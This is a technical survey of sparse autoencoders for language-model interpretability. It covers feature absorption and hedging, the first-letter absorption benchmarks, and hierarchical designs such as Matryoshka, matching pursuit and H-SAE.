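Looking for absorption in a real language model requires a parent concept that is clearly either present or absent on each token. Chanin and colleagues used first letters when they discovered absorption in 2024. "Starts with S" is the parent, and words such as "short" are its children. As with dogs, absorption reduces the number of times latents fire. Another forum post, *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically*, counts the firings of an S latent and a "short" latent across the words "Sam" and "short". The two latents fire three times in total if the S latent fires on both words, but only twice if it skips "short".

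The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply, as in "dog has the first letter:". The researchers recorded the activation vector on that last word, "dog" in this example. They also trained SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using an L1 penalty for both models and also TopK for Llama.

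Their ground truth came from linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activation vector directly. They trained one probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and ran all tests on the rest. If a probe correctly identifies the S in "short", the information is in the vector and easy to read, so an S latent that does not activate has missed something the model represents.

For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE did as well as the probes. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct cases, while at high L0 they missed few but often fired on the wrong letter. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best setting varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

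The main S latent misses some tokens because a word's own latent fires instead, as happens with "short". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main S latent usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model used that S component, they set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed only the S direction from the "short" atom and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the S from the small part of the "short" atom that pointed towards S.

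They turned this case into an automatic test:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splitting.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe gets right but on which all the main latents are silent, taking a random 200 if there are more.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of removing each latent that fires.
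4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It rose as dictionaries got wider and as they got sparser. It differed widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones. The increase with width agrees with the loss calculation, since a dictionary can absorb S into "short" only if it has a latent for "short".

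The thresholds are judgement calls, set near the middle of ranges that gave similar results. The test misses soft absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing latents on the word no longer affects the answer.

In an editing experiment, researchers switched off the latent for a word's real first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. At layers 7 to 9, edits with the best SAEs often made the model answer with the new letter, but the averages combined words whose answers changed completely with words whose answers didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the S latent can't remove an S that comes from the "short" latent. The edits also worked better with the narrower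 SAEs.

### A score that includes partial absorption

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a metric that works at every layer, so SAEBench drops the removal test and measures which latents contribute to the letter direction. They had also found, by checking cases by hand, that absorption was often partial or spread over several latents. The original test can't count these cases, which were the majority in some SAEs.

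For each token, let $M$ be the amount that the main latents add along the probe's direction, and $A$ the amount that other latents add. If the main latents supply less than the activation vector itself contains, the token's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Otherwise the score is zero. For example, if the dog latent supplies 0.3 of the dog direction on a corgi token and the corgi latent supplies 0.7, the token would score 0.7. Hard absorption would score 1, and a faithful dictionary would score 0. The benchmark averages the scores over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

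The benchmark's listed settings don't limit how many latents count towards $A$ or require them to point noticeably towards the probe, so a latent that overlaps slightly with the probe by chance also adds to the score. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts at most three latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. Scores computed under the two settings aren't comparable.

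Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although it worsened only slightly for a nested design called Matryoshka. Absorption was lower at higher L0, as expected if pressure toward sparsity causes it. The plain design with an L1 penalty scored worst. Every width was trained on the same amount of data, so undertraining of the larger dictionaries could in principle explain some of the increase. Results on Pythia-160M were quite different, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model having learned concepts like spelling less well.

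It isn't known how large a difference in absorption scores must be to be meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that most SAEBench quality metrics can't reliably separate similar SAEs, but it excluded the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality.

### How far does spelling stand in for is-a?

The sparsity argument depends only on how concepts nest and how often they occur, not on what they mean. "Corgi" always comes with "dog", just as "short" always comes with "starts with S", so if a network represents both dog and corgi as directions, training an SAE for sparsity favours merging them too. Karvonen and colleagues explain this merging with pigs and mammals, red and colour, and India and Asia (a part-of relation), but their score tests only first letters.

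The effect could easily differ in size, though. An is-a hierarchy has more levels, which increases the saving. With separate atoms for animal, dog and corgi, a corgi needs three latents with a total strength of 3. A single merged atom can represent it with a strength of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. For the same reason, the dog latent can absorb animal, and the corgi latent can absorb both animal and dog.

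The parent also makes up much more of the child with dog and corgi than with S and "short". Only a small part of the "short" atom points towards S, and a researcher who found it there would see that something was odd. A merged corgi atom looks like a normal corgi latent, and nothing about it would suggest that the dog latent has a gap.

Ground truth is also harder to get for categories than for first letters. Every English word has a definite first letter, but "mouse" may be an animal or a computer device, and a network might not represent "mammal" when a sentence is about a dog's collar. Each category would need its own probe, and an inactive parent latent would count as absorption only where the probe detects the parent concept in the activation vector. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* extends the first-letter benchmark to families of concepts on GPT-2. The spelling results show that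 absorption happens in real language models, but they can't be used to estimate how often a typical dog latent fails to activate on corgis.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

In absorption, the dog latent's encoder direction ($d - \delta c$) differs from its atom ($d$). Tying the weights forces the two to be identical, so it should prevent absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that this works in toy models. But when the follow-up post *Broken Latents* tried tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they still seemed to show absorption or something like it. Tied toy SAEs failed in the same way when they had fewer latents than true features.

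*Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) explains the failure. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one atom to cover both dogs and corgis. If that atom has length 1, the best reconstruction of a vector is its projection onto the atom. If the atom is exactly $d$, plain dogs are reconstructed perfectly, but every corgi loses its $c$ part, which is an error of 1. The average error is 0.25.

Tilting the atom slightly towards $c$ improves the average. The angle $\theta$ between the best atom and $d$ satisfies

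$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{\text{corgi}}}{p_{\text{plain}}},$$

so it is above zero whenever corgis occur. With a quarter of dog tokens being corgis, the best atom points along $d + 0.30c$. The error on corgis falls from 1 to 0.45, the error on plain dogs rises from 0 to 0.08, and the average drops to 0.17. For the proportions in the one-latent experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the formula gives a child component of 0.24, close to the quarter they measured.

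A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because corgis appear only where dogs do, and so adding some $c$ to the dog latent never makes it fire on more tokens. A penalty can help when the concepts are only correlated, because a latent that mixes in a concept that also appears alone will fire more often. If two concepts tend not to occur together, as with siblings, and only one has a latent, that latent picks up a negative amount of the other concept. A penalty again makes no difference. For example, a corgi latent in a dictionary without a poodle latent might contain a little "not poodle".

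To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to trained dictionaries and continued training. They also trained an unextended copy of each dictionary on the same text. If an old atom contained a component of a missing concept, it should lose that component once the concept gets its own latent. The hedging degree measures how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. They looked only at atoms because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its atom.

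In tests on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far worse in the narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents and below, but it was still present at the largest width. Changing L0 made much less difference. In one case, a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly links stylesheets but also links other files. The "rel" latent had apparently been representing part of the stylesheet concept as well.

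| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible part of the loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Does the corgi have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| Dog latent on a corgi | Silent or weak | Fires |
| Dog atom | Pure dog | Dog plus some corgi |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Concepts affected | Nested, or nearly so | Any that are correlated |

Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. A narrow dictionary has few child latents to absorb the parent, but many children have no latent of their own and leak into the parent's atom. Widening it gives those children their own latents, and the parent latent then starts failing to fire on them. One dictionary can have both problems. The corgi latent may have absorbed dog, while a breed too rare to have a latent still leaks into the dog atom. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to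 be the norm in SAEs on language models, since even very wide SAEs miss concepts and nearly all concepts are correlated with something.

### When several children appear at once

*HiPACE* (September 2026) gives an exact threshold for what Zhang calls absorption, in which the children disappear and only the parent remains. This is the reverse of the first-letter case.

The parent is a direction $v$ of length 1, and each child is $v + \alpha r_i$. The $r_i$ are the children's own directions, perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how much a child differs from its parent. One vector can contain several children. With $k$ children, the vector is $kv$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of their own directions. If the parent is fruit, a vector with three fruits contains three times as much of the fruit direction as a vector with one. The loss is the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$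 for every latent that fires.

A dictionary with one atom per child rebuilds the vector exactly with $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent atom needs one latent but loses everything specific to the children, so it costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent-only code is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For example, let $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. The threshold on $\lambda$ is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. At $\lambda = 0.4$, coding two children separately gives a loss of 0.8, while the parent-only code gives 0.9, so the dictionary codes the children separately. With four children, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so it codes only the parent.

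With one child present, the child code has a loss of $\lambda$ and the parent-only code has a loss of $\lambda + \alpha^2$. The parent-only code always has the higher loss, so there is no threshold. This is the normal case for an is-a hierarchy because siblings usually exclude each other. A single dog, for example, isn't both a corgi and a poodle. Siblings are also mutually exclusive by construction in the artificial trees that Chanin used to audit benchmarks. The threshold result could still apply when several children are present, as in a photograph of several breeds or a token whose vector encodes a whole list of fruits from earlier in the sentence. A narrow dictionary may also keep the parent and drop the children, but only because it has too few entries to include them.

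Neither code represents parent and child separately. The child atoms are $v + \alpha r_i$, which already include the parent, so they are merged atoms like the one for corgis. A faithful code would activate the parent latent plus one latent for each child's own direction, for a penalty of $\lambda(k + 1)$, which is always $\lambda$ more than with the merged child atoms. The setup also never produces a parent without a child, such as a dog of no stated breed, so a dictionary of merged atoms does not need a dog latent. For mutually exclusive siblings, the parent is therefore the concept at risk, as in the corgi calculation.

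Zhang first checked the threshold on artificial data, using 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. In all of them, the switch to the parent-only code came within 5.3% of the predicted point. This check compares the losses of the two codes directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs, a better test, switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children's own directions.

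The first test on a real model failed. It used Pythia-160M, a public TopK SAE and 50 WordNet families. Zhang had preregistered the prediction that families with a higher threshold would share a single strongest latent less often, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The measured correlation was +0.41. Much of this came from family size, which the formula used in place of the number of children present. Members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance. Each prompt was also built around one family member, and under the theorem the parent-only code never wins in that case.

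Zhang then developed a different measure, the gap between how well the SAE's atoms match the family's shared direction and how well they match its individual members. With family size controlled, the correlations were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On new families, with the method frozen, they were −0.61 and −0.91, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce them. This is a real regularity in the dictionary, but it is weak evidence for the threshold because, with family size held fixed, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the members differ from one another. A family of very similar members could have a well-matched shared direction without any switch between codes.

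In a final test, Zhang added family directions to Pythia's activations at layer 6 and measured how much the model's preference for the correct parent category increased. Random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child directions each raised the preference by a median of 0.0523, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

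## Does nested or step-by-step reconstruction keep the parent intact?

An ordinary SAE's loss measures only the error of the complete reconstruction, so it doesn't penalize absorption. Two designs are meant to prevent absorption without connecting the latents to each other. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct each vector from early portions of the dictionary, which may not include a corgi latent. They greatly reduce absorption in language models. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. They recovered a small artificial tree perfectly, but in language models they showed more absorption than ordinary SAEs.

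### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once: the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set of $m_n$. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds up their reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

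Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the decoder's output from the first $m_i$ latents alone. An L1 penalty on each nested dictionary or a TopK-style rule enforces sparsity, and a small extra term revives latents that never fire. The first group of latents contributes to every reconstruction and the last group only to the full one.

In the running example, plain dogs have the vector $d$ and corgis have $d + c$. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only a dog latent with the atom $d$, and the full dictionary adds a corgi latent. The squared errors on a corgi are then:

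| Code | Inner error | Full error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog latent fires, corgi atom is $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog latent silent, corgi atom is $d + c$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Silencing the dog latent on corgis still adds no error to the full reconstruction, but it doubles the error of the inner one, because the inner dictionary has no corgi latent to supply the dog direction. An early dog latent therefore has to fire on corgis too.

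An L1 penalty still pulls the other way. In the absorption proof from the previous section, a share $\delta$ of the dog direction moves into the corgi atom and the dog latent weakens to $1 - \delta$. With two nested dictionaries, the loss on a corgi becomes

$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta).$$

The $\delta^2$ term accounts for the part of the dog direction missing from the inner reconstruction, and the last term is the penalty summed over both dictionaries. The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the dog latent would fire at 0.9 on corgis, so nesting leaves a little soft absorption even in this simple case. Without nesting, the same calculation leads to full absorption for any penalty above zero.

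The protection is stronger when more of the nested dictionaries contain the dog latent without the corgi latent. If there are five dictionaries, and the dog latent is in the smallest but the corgi latent is only in the largest, silencing the dog latent adds error in each of the four smaller dictionaries.

### What nesting achieved in trained SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of features in 20 dimensions. On this tree, a standard SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, but the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. Its atoms also aligned with the true directions, apart from small overlaps.

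Bussmann and colleagues then looked at a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general female-words latent still fired on them. This example is closer to an is-a relation than spelling is, though it was picked by hand.

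The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The comparison SAE used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token around an average of K. The Matryoshka SAE used the same rule. With an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

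| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | about 3 | about 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nested training makes reconstruction only slightly worse. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructed vectors back into Gemma, the model predicted text about as well with either SAE, especially when more latents were active. The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train.

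Their experiments with other settings fit the loss calculation. Giving the small dictionaries less weight in the loss, or using three nested dictionaries instead of five, improved the model's predictions from the reconstructed vectors but increased absorption. Using ten dictionaries slightly reduced absorption but clearly worsened the predictions and the latents' interpretability scores.

The paper's other evidence is weaker. Matryoshka SAEs scored well ahead on two SAEBench tests that remove latents tied to a concept and check whether only the intended classifiers change. Chanin's audit of the benchmark found both tests unreliable. With 500 latents removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean training makes them worse. Most of the other metrics couldn't reliably distinguish between Matryoshka SAEs with one to four nesting levels, so the best number of levels remains uncertain.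 The absorption result is more reliable because the gap is so large, but it comes from a spelling task.

Researchers know which features to expect in models that play only chess or Othello. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs when few latents were active and somewhat worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suspect the chess model's small size explains the weaker results.

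A large artificial benchmark supports the language-model results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated vectors of 768 entries from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child fires only with its parent and siblings never fire together. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. They measured how well each latent's firing matched the true firing of its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, and still did best when the trees were twice as deep. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so even the best SAE missed some of the information in the vectors. The average also includes features outside the trees, so it doesn't show how well the SAEs recovered parents in particular.

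### The limits of nesting

Nesting protects a parent only if some nested dictionary contains the parent's latent without the child's. The smallest dictionary in the Gemma SAE has 2,048 latents. If the animal and dog latents are both among them, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, and the dog latent can absorb animal as it would in an ordinary SAE. Finer nesting would separate more pairs, but it reduces reconstruction quality.

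The parent also has to come before its children in the dictionary. Training fills the small dictionary with the concepts that reduce the error most, and this depends on how strongly a concept appears as well as how often. A child concept that is a fifth as common as its parent but three times as strong accounts for 1.8 times as much squared length as the parent ($0.2 \times 3^2$), so it could be placed first. If strong children are common in real networks, the early latents will not reliably represent the general concepts.

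The small dictionaries are also narrow SAEs, so they hedge, which means they mix some of the child directions into the parent's atom. The training objective still favors this mixing however long they are trained.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) add that the latents can still be redundant and can change between training runs. To find a dependable set, they repeatedly trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, kept the early latents that most affected the model's next-token predictions, and restarted with those latents' encoder directions frozen. After seven rounds, they were left with 197 latents that had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Because the directions were frozen, this shows that the latents remained useful, but not that a fresh training run would find them again.

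### Nesting by the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka for a different kind of nesting. They reconstruct each vector from its few strongest latents, then from more, and add up the errors. Every stage can use any latent in the dictionary, and only the number allowed to fire changes.

Suppose the SAE must reconstruct a corgi first with one latent and then with two. Separate atoms for $d$ and $c$ leave an error of 1 in the first reconstruction and 0 in the second. A merged corgi atom leaves no error in either. Nesting by sparsity level therefore rewards the merged atom, at least in this example, whereas nesting by dictionary size penalizes it. The early reconstructions may still be coarse, but only in the sense that they use few latents, and one of those latents can be as specific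 as "corgi".

### Different penalties for different groups

In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren change the sparsity penalty instead. Their exponentially weighted group SAE divides its latents into five groups and halves the penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

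In the dog and corgi calculation, turning off the dog latent lowers the loss in proportion to that latent's own penalty. The incentive to turn off a broad latent is therefore weaker when its group is lightly penalized. Some incentive remains, because the penalty is still above zero and no inner reconstruction gets worse when the dog latent is off.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

A standard encoder computes the strengths of all its latents at once from the original vector. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. Their SAE, called MP-SAE, has no separate encoder weights. It uses the atoms themselves, here with length 1, to decide what fires:

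1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom and choose the atom with the largest one.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's strength, and subtract that amount of the atom from the residual.
4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the steps run out.

Suppose a corgi token has the vector $1.5d + c$. With separate atoms $d$ for dog and $c$ for corgi, the first dot products are 1.5 and 1, so the algorithm picks the dog atom and subtracts $1.5d$. The residual is $c$, which the corgi atom matches exactly in the second step. The algorithm therefore picks the parent first and then the child that adds detail, as a hierarchy would suggest.

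After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. If the atom is $u$ and the residual before the step is $r$, the new residual is $r - (u \cdot r)u$, and its dot product with $u$ is $u \cdot r - u \cdot r = 0$. Later subtractions can bring back some overlap with $u$, although Costa and colleagues found that the residuals in their SAEs were often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far.

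They link this to a property they call conditional orthogonality, which they adapt from the geometry Park and colleagues described. It requires atoms at different levels of a hierarchy to be perpendicular but allows those at the same level to overlap.

### Matching pursuit on an artificial tree

Costa and colleagues tested this on a tree of 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Parents are perpendicular to their children, and the experimenters could vary how much siblings overlapped.

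When sibling directions had no overlap or moderate overlap (a correlation of 0.3), MP-SAE recovered every direction and activated the right latents at the right strengths. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children in both settings. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, but two of the four runs shown without sibling overlap failed to recover the correct set of active latents. Even their successful runs gave sibling atoms a negative overlap that the true directions didn't have. Hedging could explain this, because if the dog atom contains a little corgi and a little poodle, the corgi latent has to cancel the poodle part.

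At a correlation of 0.6, MP-SAE only partly recovered the overlap between siblings. At 0.9, every design did worse, and MP-SAE kept parents separate from children but weakened the similarity between siblings.

### Why the result reverses in language models

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, trained several SAE designs with 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but did significantly worse than plain TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting.

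*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) had found the same on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 32,000 latents. MP-SAEs reconstructed best but absorbed much more than BatchTopK SAEs, while Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worst and absorbed least. It was also harder to identify a given concept from one or a few MP-SAE latents. MP-SAEs took roughly 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, because each step of the algorithm takes as much computation as a full run of a standard encoder. A version with a fixed number of steps trained more than three times as fast.

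The algorithm does nothing to prevent merged atoms. Suppose the corgi vector is again $1.5d + c$, but the $c$ atom is replaced by a merged atom $m$ of length 1 that points along $d + c$. The first dot products are 1.77 for $m$ and 1.5 for $d$, so the algorithm picks $m$. This leaves a residual of $0.25d - 0.25c$. In the second step the dog latent fires at only 0.25, although the vector's dog component is 1.5, which is an example of soft absorption. If the dog and corgi strengths had been equal, the merged atom would have reconstructed the whole vector in one step and the dog latent wouldn't have fired at all.

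The right-angle property holds here too, since the residual after the first step is perpendicular to $m$. This guarantees that the next atom explains something new, but not that the first atom was the parent.

Which dictionary training prefers depends on how many steps the algorithm may take:

| Steps allowed | Error with atoms $d$ and $c$ | Error with atoms $d$ and $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.125 |
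| Two | 0 | 0.0625 |

The merged atom is much better when there are few steps, but the separate atoms are better when there are enough, because the merged atom's fixed ratio of dog to corgi doesn't match this token's.

On the artificial tree, MP-SAE could take as many steps as it needed. An input contained at most two concepts, and Costa and colleagues let MP-SAE continue until the residual was nearly zero or the set of active latents stopped changing. They held the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true average for the tree. MP-SAE was therefore not under the pressure to use few latents that causes absorption, and the comparison doesn't show that choosing atoms in sequence would have prevented absorption under that pressure. In a language model, a token's vector probably contains far more concepts than the SAE has active latents, so merging a parent and child frees a step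 for another concept. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* gives a similar explanation, that absorption improves reconstruction for a given number of active latents and that a more flexible encoder is better at exploiting this.

The stopping rule can't be the only difference, though, because two of the Gemma MP-SAEs also stopped when the residual fell below a threshold, and they still showed heavy absorption. Their loose thresholds left a substantial residual, so the pressure to explain a lot in each step may have remained.

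Overlap between unrelated directions is another likely cause. Twenty directions fit into 20 dimensions without overlap, but superposition makes the directions in a language model overlap. The residual will then partly match atoms for concepts that aren't present, and matching pursuit can use those atoms to reduce the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by storing their artificial features in fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, with 25 latents active. As the overlap grew, most SAEs reconstructed less well. MP-SAEs reconstructed better, but their latents matched the true features less well.

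The overlap between atoms in trained MP-SAE dictionaries is also consistent with absorption. On image models and a small language model, Costa and colleagues found that the atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of standard SAEs, but that the atoms chosen for any one input overlapped less. They take this as evidence of conditional orthogonality. Absorption would produce the same pattern, because a dog atom and a merged corgi atom overlap strongly, but once the algorithm has chosen the corgi atom, little of the dog direction is left to reconstruct. They didn't measure absorption in these models, so we can't tell from the overlap alone which explanation is right.

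Costa and colleagues say they wanted to examine what a different assumption about the data would reveal, not to build a better SAE. Their result shows that choosing latents one at a time can recover a hierarchy when the directions barely overlap and there are many steps. There is currently much better evidence for Matryoshka training as a way to keep a parent latent, such as one for dogs, intact in a language model.

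### Parents without links

Even if nesting works perfectly, so that the animal, dog and corgi latents all fire on a corgi, nothing in the SAE connects them. Cao and colleagues make this criticism of both Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, which learn their latents as an independent set.

In a Matryoshka SAE, a latent's group only roughly indicates how general the latent is. The last group of the Gemma dictionary has 34,816 latents, and each could have any of the 30,720 earlier latents as its parent, or no parent. The loss also doesn't stop a corgi latent from firing when the dog latent is off. Matching pursuit orders latents separately for each input. Dog may come before corgi on one token and after it on another, and the algorithm may choose latents for grammar or the topic of the text between them.

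## What happens when the tree is built into the dictionary?

An SAE can also store the tree by recording which latent is the parent of which. In most such designs, a gate keeps a child latent off unless its parent is on, so a corgi latent linked to a dog latent can fire only when the dog latent does. In one design, the links affect only training, and a child can still fire without its parent.

The idea is older than SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces it to work by Jenatton and colleagues on tree-structured sparse coding, in which a penalty makes the set of active atoms conform to a given tree. The newer designs must learn both the tree and the atoms.

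### A small dictionary inside each latent

Muchane and colleagues designed their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, around the additive picture in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a remainder. The top level is an ordinary SAE, but each of its latents also has a small dictionary of its own. The dog latent's small dictionary should hold the breeds. The H-SAE processes an activation vector $x$ in four steps:

1. The top-level encoder computes a strength for every top-level latent and keeps the 32 strongest.
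2. For each latent $j$ that it keeps, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects $x$ into that latent's own subspace, which has only four or eight dimensions.
3. A miniature SAE encodes the projected vector and keeps only its strongest latent, the child.
4. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, carries the child's contribution back to the full space, where it joins the parent's.

The output is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\text{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x) \right),$$

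where $z_j$ is the parent's strength and $d_j$ its atom. A parent can have only one active child at a time, which suits siblings that exclude each other, such as breeds. Each parent has either 16 or 64 children, and they belong to it from the start of training. Only 32 of the small dictionaries run on any token, so they add little computation.

The main part of the loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + 0.1\,\|x - \hat{x}^{\text{high}}\|_2^2,$$

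where $\hat{x}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Muchane and colleagues added the second term so that the top-level latents would mean something by themselves and not merely switch their small dictionaries on. It does the same job as the inner reconstruction in a Matryoshka SAE, because the error of the parents alone grows if a corgi child takes over part of the dog direction. Without the second term, the reconstruction error would give no reason to prefer a strong dog latent over a weak one.

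The loss also includes a small L1 penalty and a term that pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the other latents' atoms. In ablations on Gemma's token vectors, neither seemed necessary for interpretable families, though Muchane and colleagues judged this by eye. Without whitening the token vectors, the latents had no coherent meaning. The main experiments nevertheless used ordinary distance on internal activations.

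### What the H-SAE learned on Gemma

Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected while the model read Wikipedia in many languages. The H-SAE reconstructed these vectors much better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. The comparison isn't quite even, because the standard SAE had 32 active latents while the H-SAE had 32 parents and up to 32 children, so some of the gain may come from the extra active latents.

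On the first-letter test, the H-SAE showed less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary widened. Absorption did not fall to zero, which makes sense because the gate protects only linked pairs.

Another test looked for needless splitting by language. An ordinary SAE may have separate latents for a French full stop and an English one, even though the language model shares many features across languages. Muchane and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate 1,000 short English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Their score counts the latents that appear in only one of the two sets, from which the overlap follows:

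| Language pair | Shared latents out of 8, H-SAE | Shared latents out of 8, standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| English and Spanish | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| English and German | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French and German | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish and German | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The improvement is consistent but modest, at a little under one latent in eight. Word order also differs between languages, so the last tokens of two translations may not correspond, which would lower the overlap for both SAEs.

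The learned families look sensible, but many aren't is-a families, because some of the children aren't kinds of their parent. An airport latent has one child for US airports, which are a kind of airport, and another that fires on the token "airport". A latent for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". But a marriage latent has a child for divorce, which is not a kind of marriage, and a "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area.

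The H-SAE can also select a child that is barely active. It selects the strongest child of every active parent, even when none fits, and its activation function allows small negative values. In one run on token vectors, the word "Queen" activated a latent for kings at 0.53, but the selected child, which responds most to words like "crown", had a strength of −0.0009. Muchane and colleagues observe that children are strongly active only when they are relevant. Interpreting the tree therefore requires looking at a child's strength as well as whether the H-SAE selected it.

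### Linked dictionaries without a gate

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called HSAE, without the hyphen. It consists of several complete SAEs of increasing size, each of which reconstructs the whole activation vector on its own. Links connect latents in one SAE to latents in the next larger one. The main version has four levels, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and about 50 are active at each level.

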